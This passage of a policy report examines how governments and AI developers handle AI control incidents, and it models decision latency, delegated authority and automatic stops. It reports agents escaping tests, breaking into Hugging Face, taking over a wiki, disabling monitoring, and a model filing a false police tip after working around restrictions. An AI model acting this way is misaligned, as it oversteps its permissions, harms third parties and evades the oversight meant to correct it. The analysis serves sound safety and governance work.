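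OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. It will define severity levels and specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams are involved, and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. These provisions are close to what NIST, NSA and CISA recommended two months later. However, OpenAI's published list of decisions does not include notifying the government, so an outsider can't tell who at the company would decide to do that, or at what severity level.

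### California's lawsuit

The attorneys general were a faster channel than the reporting laws. In August, 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November.

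The suit accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. If a court counted only one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, so the court order would probably matter much more to the company.

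According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these allegations, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or have stayed inside the company. If the numbers are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents, and state investigators, who had the power to compel answers, learned about the rest by asking.

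Two incidents outside the lawsuit's main subject also suggest that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents took over a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after journalists reported it. Some employees had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). The other incident involved the software library RubyGems. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned its agents were responsible only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found the evidence.

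OpenAI responded that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had added. The first point has some support, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own that summer. But it isn't relevant to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI said about itself.

### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

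In July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic described the wider problem on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a considerable loss, because the company needs to know how its agents behave online.

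Nobody in Philadelphia could have been expected to report the incident. Hugging Face could see an intruder on its servers, but a police department gets useless tips all the time and would have no reason to suspect that one came from an AI test. Only Anthropic had the records that explained this tip, so the department depended on the company to check them. The delay did no known harm because the tip went nowhere. If it had named a real person, detectives might have spent part of those two months investigating that person because of a chatbot's tip.

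The existing channels also fit this case poorly. The model used a public form that anyone could use, so CISA's playbook and PPD-41 would hardly apply. Nobody was injured, so California's law wouldn't require a report. Under the October practices, companies should tell affected parties and the government about control incidents, but the agencies released the practices 11 days after Anthropic's announcement.

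It is unclear whether Anthropic reached the affected federal agencies through a contact it already had, such as CAISI, or approached each one separately. A single federal contact could have passed one notice to all of them. A developer would need to reach a city police department another way, perhaps by calling its ordinary duty desk. OpenAI's message to a general inbox in Australia suggests that developers often don't know whom to call when an agent turns up on a public website.

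### The export-control order against Anthropic

In this case, the government sent the urgent message to the company. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model belonged to the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July.

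The government and Anthropic already had a standing channel through CAISI, but the voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models wasn't ready until August, so the department used export controls instead. It had to work out how to apply them to an AI model, and Anthropic could hardly have rehearsed its response.

An order like this is the only quick way in the American system to make an unwilling developer act, since CISA can only ask developers to cooperate. The June case is therefore the best evidence that the government could intervene in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the government could intervene in a control incident, because withdrawing a product from customers doesn't stop a copy of an agent running on somebody else's server. Export controls also might not cover a test inside an American company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

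Withdrawing a model can also weaken security. A company that was using it to find flaws in its own software would lose access on the same day as everyone else. Officials may have decided that the withdrawal was worth this loss, but Conner, in an analysis published four months later, still treats much of how the government makes such decisions as an open question. Neither the June executive order nor the announcements of CAISI's agreements explains how much warning a developer would get, or what it would have to show to have its models restored.

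The White House's later request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 was probably easier for both sides, since OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that people were already using.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are keeping their methods secret. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

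The companies had told the US government before the public. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move, so they got practical advice three days before the companies' statement. The timing suggests that the agency was acting on the discovery.

Britain heard about the discovery from the American government. Its National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The centre also saw no immediate threat. Its parent agency, GCHQ, has shared secrets with the NSA for decades, so officials probably had a secure route and people on both sides who could understand the mathematics. UK AISI's broad agreements with the two developers would have been a less natural route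 for such a secret.

This was the most orderly of the four cases and the easiest for the companies, because they had done nothing wrong. No agent had attacked anyone, so there were no victims to answer to and little for a prosecutor to investigate. Security researchers also have a long tradition of reporting flaws privately and publishing only after others have had time to protect themselves. A developer whose agent had just broken into a hospital would have more reason to hesitate before disclosing it.

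The public announcement still caused some alarm. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, which made an attack harder but left banks and investors to guess what was at risk. It isn't yet clear which office the companies told first, or how long the government knew before the NSA gave its advice.

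### Standing and improvised steps

| Case | Steps with an existing route | Steps that people improvised | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's report to law enforcement; OpenAI's report of a software flaw to JFrog | The exchange about credentials that revealed OpenAI's responsibility | Whether anyone told CISA or CAISI, and who briefed the White House |
| Philadelphia police | None that is publicly known | Probably Anthropic's notice to the police | How Anthropic reached the federal agencies |
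| Export controls | The legal power itself | Its use on an AI model | How much warning Anthropic had |
| Cryptography | Probably the American briefing to Britain | The joint public statement by two competitors | Which US office heard first, and when |

The existing channels mostly came from ordinary cybersecurity and intelligence work. People knew how to report a crime or a software flaw, and American officials knew how to brief their British counterparts. The companies had much less guidance to follow when the problem was an agent's own behaviour. Federal guidance for such incidents came out only in October, so it would be unfair to judge it by what happened in July.

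Four cases are also too few to show how often the channels work, and they are not a random sample. They became public because a company, a victim or a government announced them. An incident that a developer and CISA resolved quickly and quietly, or that the developer hid, might never appear in the news. California's figures suggest that OpenAI alone has had dozens of other incidents. All four cases involve Anthropic or OpenAI, which have lawyers, security teams and contacts in Washington that a small developer would lack.

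None of the cases tested whether officials could stop an agent while it was doing damage. Hugging Face had removed the intruder before making its announcement, and OpenAI shut down its own tests. No agency had to take charge, find a copy of the agent on a foreign server or persuade a data centre to disconnect a customer.

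## Government decision time against the speed of AI incidents

Whether a government can stop an agent that is still doing damage depends heavily on decision latency, the time from the start of an incident until a government decision takes effect. A decision that takes three days may be quick enough for an incident that grows over months, but it is too late for one that ends within hours.

### The six parts of the delay

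Decision latency is the sum of six shorter times:

latency = detect + recognise + notify + convene + decide + act

Suppose an agent escapes from its developer on a Friday afternoon and a government decision stops it 72 hours later. The hours below are invented.

| Part | Hours | What takes the time | What a standing channel can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 | Nobody has noticed the first signal | Very little |
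| Recognise | 20 | Engineers think the signal is a noisy test | A little, if an outsider's warning reaches them |
| Notify | 10 | The company looks for the right office, and its lawyers read the message | A lot: cut this to about 1 hour |
| Convene | 6 | Officials find the people who understand the model and the victims | A lot: cut this to about 1 hour |
| Decide | 4 | Senior officials argue over the options | Something, if staff wrote the options beforehand |
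| Act | 2 | A data centre disconnects the agent's servers | Little |

A good channel would save 14 of the 72 hours here, and most of the remaining 58 would pass before the government heard anything. A channel does not itself detect an intruder or find a copy of an agent on a rented server. At OpenAI, much of the delay before the Hugging Face break-in was in recognizing the problem, since staff investigated an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

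The sum is correct only if each step waits for the previous one, but some can overlap. If the developer calls as soon as it sees the odd signal, officials can gather while engineers are still working out what it means. In the example, the 16 hours of notifying and convening would then fit inside the 20 hours of recognising, and the total would drop to 56 hours. However, officials would sometimes have to meet on a weekend because of a noisy test.

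### What each hour costs

In a simple growth model where harm doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *T* hours multiplies the harm by 2^(T/d). The table gives this multiplier for several doubling times.

| Harm doubles every | 6-hour delay | 24-hour delay | 72-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 64 | About 17 million | Larger than any real total |
| 6 hours | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Day | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
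| Week | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.35 |

Suppose an agent has copied itself to ten servers when the clock starts, and the copies double every six hours. After 72 hours there would be 40,960 copies. If officials acted a day sooner, there would be 2,560, a sixteenth as many. The standing channel saves 14 hours, which would cut the 72-hour number to about a fifth.

If the copies doubled only once a week, the ten servers would become 12 after two days and 13 or 14 after three. Officials should probably then spend the extra day checking the facts, because a mistaken order to a data centre might do more damage than one or two more copies.

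In the model, it also helps to slow an incident before anyone can stop it. If a cloud provider limited how quickly new customers could rent servers, and this lengthened the doubling time from six hours to twelve, the multiplier over 72 hours would fall from 4,096 to 64. A complete stop after 36 hours would have the same effect. The provider could set such a limit without knowing who was behind the growth.

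Officials would rarely know the doubling time in advance. Covid-19 cases in Britain doubled about every three days in March 2020. The Code Red computer worm of 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes, and the Slammer worm of 2003 every 8.5 seconds. There seems to be no good public estimate for escaped AI agents. A duty officer could make a rough one by asking the developer how many systems the agent had reached at two different times.

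### Where the model fails

Exponential growth stops when it runs out of targets. At the Slammer worm's speed, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, which was about as many vulnerable machines as the worm could find. By the tenth minute, the exponential formula would have predicted far more infections than there were vulnerable machines. Once harm has levelled off, another day's delay no longer multiplies it, although victims still need help.

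Some harm also happens all at once. If an agent deletes a hospital's records with a single command, there is no doubling time to estimate, and no later decision by officials can reduce the deletion. They can only help with recovery afterwards or require better backups beforehand.

Harm that builds unseen is the most awkward case for planners. The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds hack were in their victims' networks for months before anyone raised an alarm. An AI agent could also collect passwords for six weeks and use them all in one afternoon. Someone who timed the incident from that afternoon would miss the first six weeks and conclude that it had moved too fast for anyone to stop. Better detection would help most in such cases.

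### Response times in past emergencies

No government has yet had to stop a fast AI control incident, so the best measurements come from other computer system failures. In the four cases below, the harm spread within minutes or hours, and it was mostly companies or machines that stopped it.

| Emergency | Speed of the harm | What stopped it | An early public step by government |
|---|---|---|---|
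| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | The main US share futures contract fell more than 5% in under five minutes | An exchange's automatic five-second pause | Regulators approved pauses for individual shares five weeks later |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | The firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes | The firm's engineers | The regulator fined the firm the following year |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | Some large networks failed within minutes | Mostly companies disconnecting their machines | Ukrainian police seized the servers that had spread it a week later |
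| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes | CISA published an alert about 11 hours after the update went out |

In the flash crash, automated trading programs sold futures to each other faster than people could follow. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause, and some briefly traded for a cent. The older circuit breaker for the whole market didn't trigger because it required a fall of about 10%, and the market fell slightly less than that.

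Knight Capital is closer to an AI control incident because the firm's own software did the damage. A technician had failed to update one of eight servers, and when the market opened, that server began sending millions of unwanted orders. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the underlying error before trading started, but nobody treated them as alarms. Engineers then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. A direct line to the regulator would hardly have helped, because staff took most of the 45-minute incident to recognize the problem.

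NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers hid in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread automatically and wiped computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk needed more than two hours to disconnect its global network, then about ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia, which was far too late to limit the damage, though sanctions don't depend on acting within hours. The Ukrainian police raid on the accounting firm on 4 July was more useful. Officials said it had stopped a second attack, and the firm could not have been relied on to remove its own servers.

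CrowdStrike found the mistake behind its outage and issued a correction in only 78 minutes. But the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand over the next ten days. CISA's alert came too late to prevent any crashes, but it warned that criminals were already using the outage to trick people, a danger that was still growing. The hours in the table count only public steps, so officials may have been phoning airlines and hospitals well before the alert.

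People remember cases like these four because they were sudden, so they probably overstate how fast emergencies usually unfold. They still show that a government without preparation is unlikely to do much in the first hour.

### Exercises on AI crises

Researchers have also asked officials to rehearse AI crises. The most detailed public account describes a RAND exercise in which players acted as a committee of the National Security Council. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, in two-hour sessions that needed no preparation.

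In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

The players struggled mainly because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and, in that case, wanted to prevent further moves near Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. It would be hard to mobilise forces against China while asking for its cooperation.

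They dealt with this partly by looking for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems. This may be the most useful finding for speeding up decisions, because officials could approve such steps while investigators were still working.

Players in every session wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable, how to reach the companies that ran them, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Players in one session pointed out that the agents might also have compromised the phones, so officials would need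 a separate, trusted way to talk. In all four sessions, players wanted a back channel to China that the two countries had set up beforehand.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. The exercise began with the committee already assembled and a briefing prepared, so it tested how the committee made decisions but left out most of the time real officials would lose before the meeting.

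*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

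Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to judge the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They found that warning the most exposed organisations with specific advice was more useful than making a general announcement.

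The six-part sum doesn't include political embarrassment, which could easily add hours to the decision. Governments that have invested in an AI company, or depend on one for military work, could reduce this delay by letting an official outside the sponsoring department order the first precautions.

Several other exercises looked at different dangers:

- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten sessions with 119 participants. Somebody accidentally released a virus designed with AI, which caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would shorten detection.
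- IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology. Players represented US departments and agencies, and had to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough then complicated the picture.
- Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging ones, partly because they may have little time.
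- In April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft spent half a day at the Pentagon. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the aim was to speed up the use of AI agents for defence. It was the second exercise in the series.
- Members of the House of Representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

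Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are also preparing for their worst cases, including a public backlash. A company that has planned what to say to angry customers may not have decided whom to call in government, so companies and governments would do well to rehearse together.

The published accounts of the RAND exercises describe what players wanted and where they disagreed, but don't give timings for each step. A drill would measure delays better if it started with a junior engineer's odd alert at 2 am, gave the officials on duty no warning, and recorded when each of the six steps ended.

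### Authority delegated in advance

The quickest way to shorten decision time during an incident is to make part of the decision beforehand. A senior official can authorise a duty officer to take specified steps when specified conditions are met, so the officer can act without calling a meeting.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how letting lower-level officials decide can save time. At about 9:45 am, an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, a manager at the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Controllers landed about 4,500 planes. But an order to shoot down a hijacked plane had to come from the White House, and it reached the air defence staff at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. Within weeks, the Pentagon had authorised two generals to give that order themselves if there was no time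 to reach the president.

CISA now recommends delegated authority for responding to cyberattacks that use AI. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November and sent to subscribers on 1 December, covers software that attackers use to automate parts of a break-in with AI agents. By then, the agency had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. The attackers use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and reach more victims.

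Much of CISA's advice is standard, such as fixing known flaws promptly and putting barriers between parts of a network. Its advice on incident response bears more directly on decision time. CISA wants organisations to name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and engineers have tested. A hospital could decide in advance that the technician on duty may disconnect the billing system without first reaching the finance director. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes this as a call for "advance authorization".

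CISA also tells organisations to rehearse their plans and practise saving evidence quickly. It suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working. The day after the alert's date, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant to help organisations respond faster and to "streamline reporting", according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.

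The alert is about AI agents used by criminals and spies, but a developer could use the same kind of authorisation for its own agents. The alert sets no target time for containment, and it covers what organisations do on their own networks. It doesn't list the steps a government duty officer could take without seeking approval, and much of the delay in convening and deciding would occur there.

A junior officer with delegated authority will sometimes be wrong. The growth model can help set the limits of that authority. Suppose an alarm has a 15% chance of being real, the harm so far is $1 million, and isolating the servers for a day would cost their owner $1 million. If harm doubles every six hours, waiting a day to be sure adds $15 million in harm when the alarm is real, or $2.25 million on average. Acting at once wastes $850,000 on average, because 85% of such alarms are false. That is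 less than the expected harm from waiting, so the officer should act at once. If harm doubles once a week, waiting adds only about $16,000 on average, and the officer should check first.

Delegation therefore suits fast incidents and easily reversed steps best. An officer might be allowed to request a four-hour isolation that lapses unless a senior official confirms it. Governments would also have to decide who compensates a company after a false alarm. If nobody does, data centre operators will argue with the officer and use up the time that delegation saved.

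Preparation includes deciding what is worth waking a senior official for. Military commanders usually list the facts they need immediately, so their staff don't have to guess. DiMolfetta reports that CISA's November plan for its staff uses similar military and intelligence terms. Such a list is easy to write, but a long one would bring back false alarms.

### Automatic stops

Even a duty officer is too slow for a flash crash, so markets rely on automatic circuit breakers. Under current American rules, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes until the next day. A fall of 7% or 13% late in the day doesn't trigger a pause, because the market is about to close anyway. The pauses need no human decision, and they give people time to find out what is happening. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% breaker went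 off four times.

The equivalent for AI agents might be software that pauses a test when an agent contacts a forbidden address, or when the number of running agents doubles without an explanation. OpenAI is building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alarm. Cloud providers could limit how many servers a new account can rent per hour. That would lengthen the doubling time for every agent trying to spread by renting servers through new accounts, including agents the provider doesn't know about.

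A badly designed circuit breaker can cause the panic it is supposed to calm. In January 2016, China introduced one for its stock market that paused trading after a 5% fall and halted it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and trading ended early on two of the first four days. The second time, the market was open for less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the breaker that night.

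Automatic stops for AI agents would have drawbacks. A false alarm could interrupt a hospital's AI system or ruin a training run that had taken weeks. A competitor or spy who learned what triggers a stop might cause one deliberately. An agent with enough access could also switch the mechanism off, as some of OpenAI's agents did with the company's monitoring. The stop should therefore run on separate equipment. For systems that people's lives depend on, it should switch to a simpler backup instead of shutting everything down.

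Exchanges can also pause trading for almost everybody at once, because nearly all trading in a given contract passes through one exchange. But copies of an AI agent might be running at twenty cloud providers in eight countries, and no single switch would stop them all. So automatic stops are most promising inside the developer's own network, before an agent has left it.

### Containment by the company first

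The developer is usually the only organisation that can stop its agents within minutes, so it makes sense for it to act without waiting for the government, while telling the government what is happening. The October guidance also leaves most of the work to companies.

Anthropic did something like this in September 2025, after it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations at once. AI agents carried out 80–90% of the operation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, without waiting for officials. It also notified victims, and it coordinated with the authorities before it had finished investigating. However, the attackers depended on Anthropic's service, which made them much easier to cut off than an agent running elsewhere.

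In the growth model, early partial containment can greatly reduce the harm the government faces when its decision takes effect. If harm doubles every six hours and the company halves the growth rate after the first six hours, harm grows about 90-fold over 72 hours instead of 4,096-fold.

The government also has to work with less reliable information. The company's first account will contain mistakes, and the company might keep officials away by saying it has contained the incident. Its early notice should therefore explain how engineers checked that the agents had stopped.

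### Duty officers and regular drills

A fast government response depends on somebody answering at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock needs just over four people working 40 hours each, and five or six once leave, illness and training are included. CISA and CAISI would need ten to twelve people between them for each to have one AI specialist awake at all times. A government can afford that, but people with these skills are scarce, and on most nights they would have little to do. A cheaper arrangement would have a general duty officer awake and a specialist on call who must answer within 15 minutes.

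Britain has a good base for responding to AI incidents. COBR is the British government's system for coordinating its response to emergencies. The Cabinet Office formed the COBR Directorate in 2025 by joining the team that handles sudden crises with the one that works on long-term resilience. In the following year, the directorate supported responses to winter storms, terrorist attacks and an outbreak of hantavirus on a ship. Its staff therefore practise convening for real emergencies far more often than an office that dealt only with AI could. None of the emergencies on its published list was an AI incident, so the staff may be less practised at finding someone who understands an AI model.

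Drills keep the phone numbers current and show whether a delegated power works in practice, for example whether a data centre's night staff would believe the caller. A two-hour exercise requires little beyond the participants' time, so officials could run one every few months and compare the six times with those from earlier drills. Repeating the same scenario would eventually prepare people only for that scenario. Agencies should publish at least the times, because secret drills would do little to reassure a developer that somebody will answer.

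### Is government too slow to matter?

A sceptic could conclude from the flash crash that governments should leave fast incidents to companies. An exchange's five-second trading pause helped more than anything officials did that afternoon. In May 2017 a security researcher largely stopped the WannaCry ransomware on the day it appeared by registering a web address he had found in its code. An AI agent can work through the night, and its developer can switch it off faster than a committee can decide what to do. On this view, money for hotlines and exercises would be better spent on sandboxes, monitors and automatic stops.

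This argument is right about the first hour. If the aim is to stop an agent still inside its developer's network, improving the monitor is almost certainly a better investment than improving the phone line. The argument also correctly implies that laws with reporting deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days won't help anyone contain a fast incident.

It wrongly assumes that every AI incident unfolds as fast as a flash crash. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so officials who heard about the early signs would have had weeks to ask questions. Even incidents that start quickly can have a long second stage, in which copies remain on rented servers or thieves use stolen passwords. The Ukrainian police raid came a week after NotPetya and still appears to have been worthwhile.

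Governments also have powers that developers lack. During a storm in January 2026, the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. A developer can email its own customers, and CrowdStrike told its customers how to repair their machines long before CISA's alert. But a developer can't reach every hospital that an agent might attack next, and may not know which hospitals those are. CISA can combine one developer's warning with reports from victims and allied agencies. The Canadian government's cyber centre, for example, contributed to the alert of 30 November.

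If a cloud provider refuses to disconnect a server, the AI developer can complain or go to court, but only the state can make the provider comply. Whether it could do so quickly depends on the law. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warns that the British government lacks the emergency powers it would need in an AI disaster, TIME reports. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wants officials to be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Britain is preparing to review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its main emergency law, and could use the review to decide on these powers. A minister could use broad powers to silence a company, so they should expire quickly and allow an appeal to a court.

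Governments are most clearly needed when someone has to speak to another country. If an American AI agent reached a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to hear from Washington that it was an accident, and an email from the developer would hardly be enough. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that a crisis could push countries into the global coordination they have so far failed to achieve, and recommends preparing for it beforehand. The European exercises support this advice, because officials found that they needed other governments' help and couldn't negotiate it in time.

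The sceptic's case justifies letting engineers and software handle the first hour, but not leaving officials uninformed during it. An official who hears about an incident at noon on Friday can have a warning, a legal order and a message to another government ready by evening.
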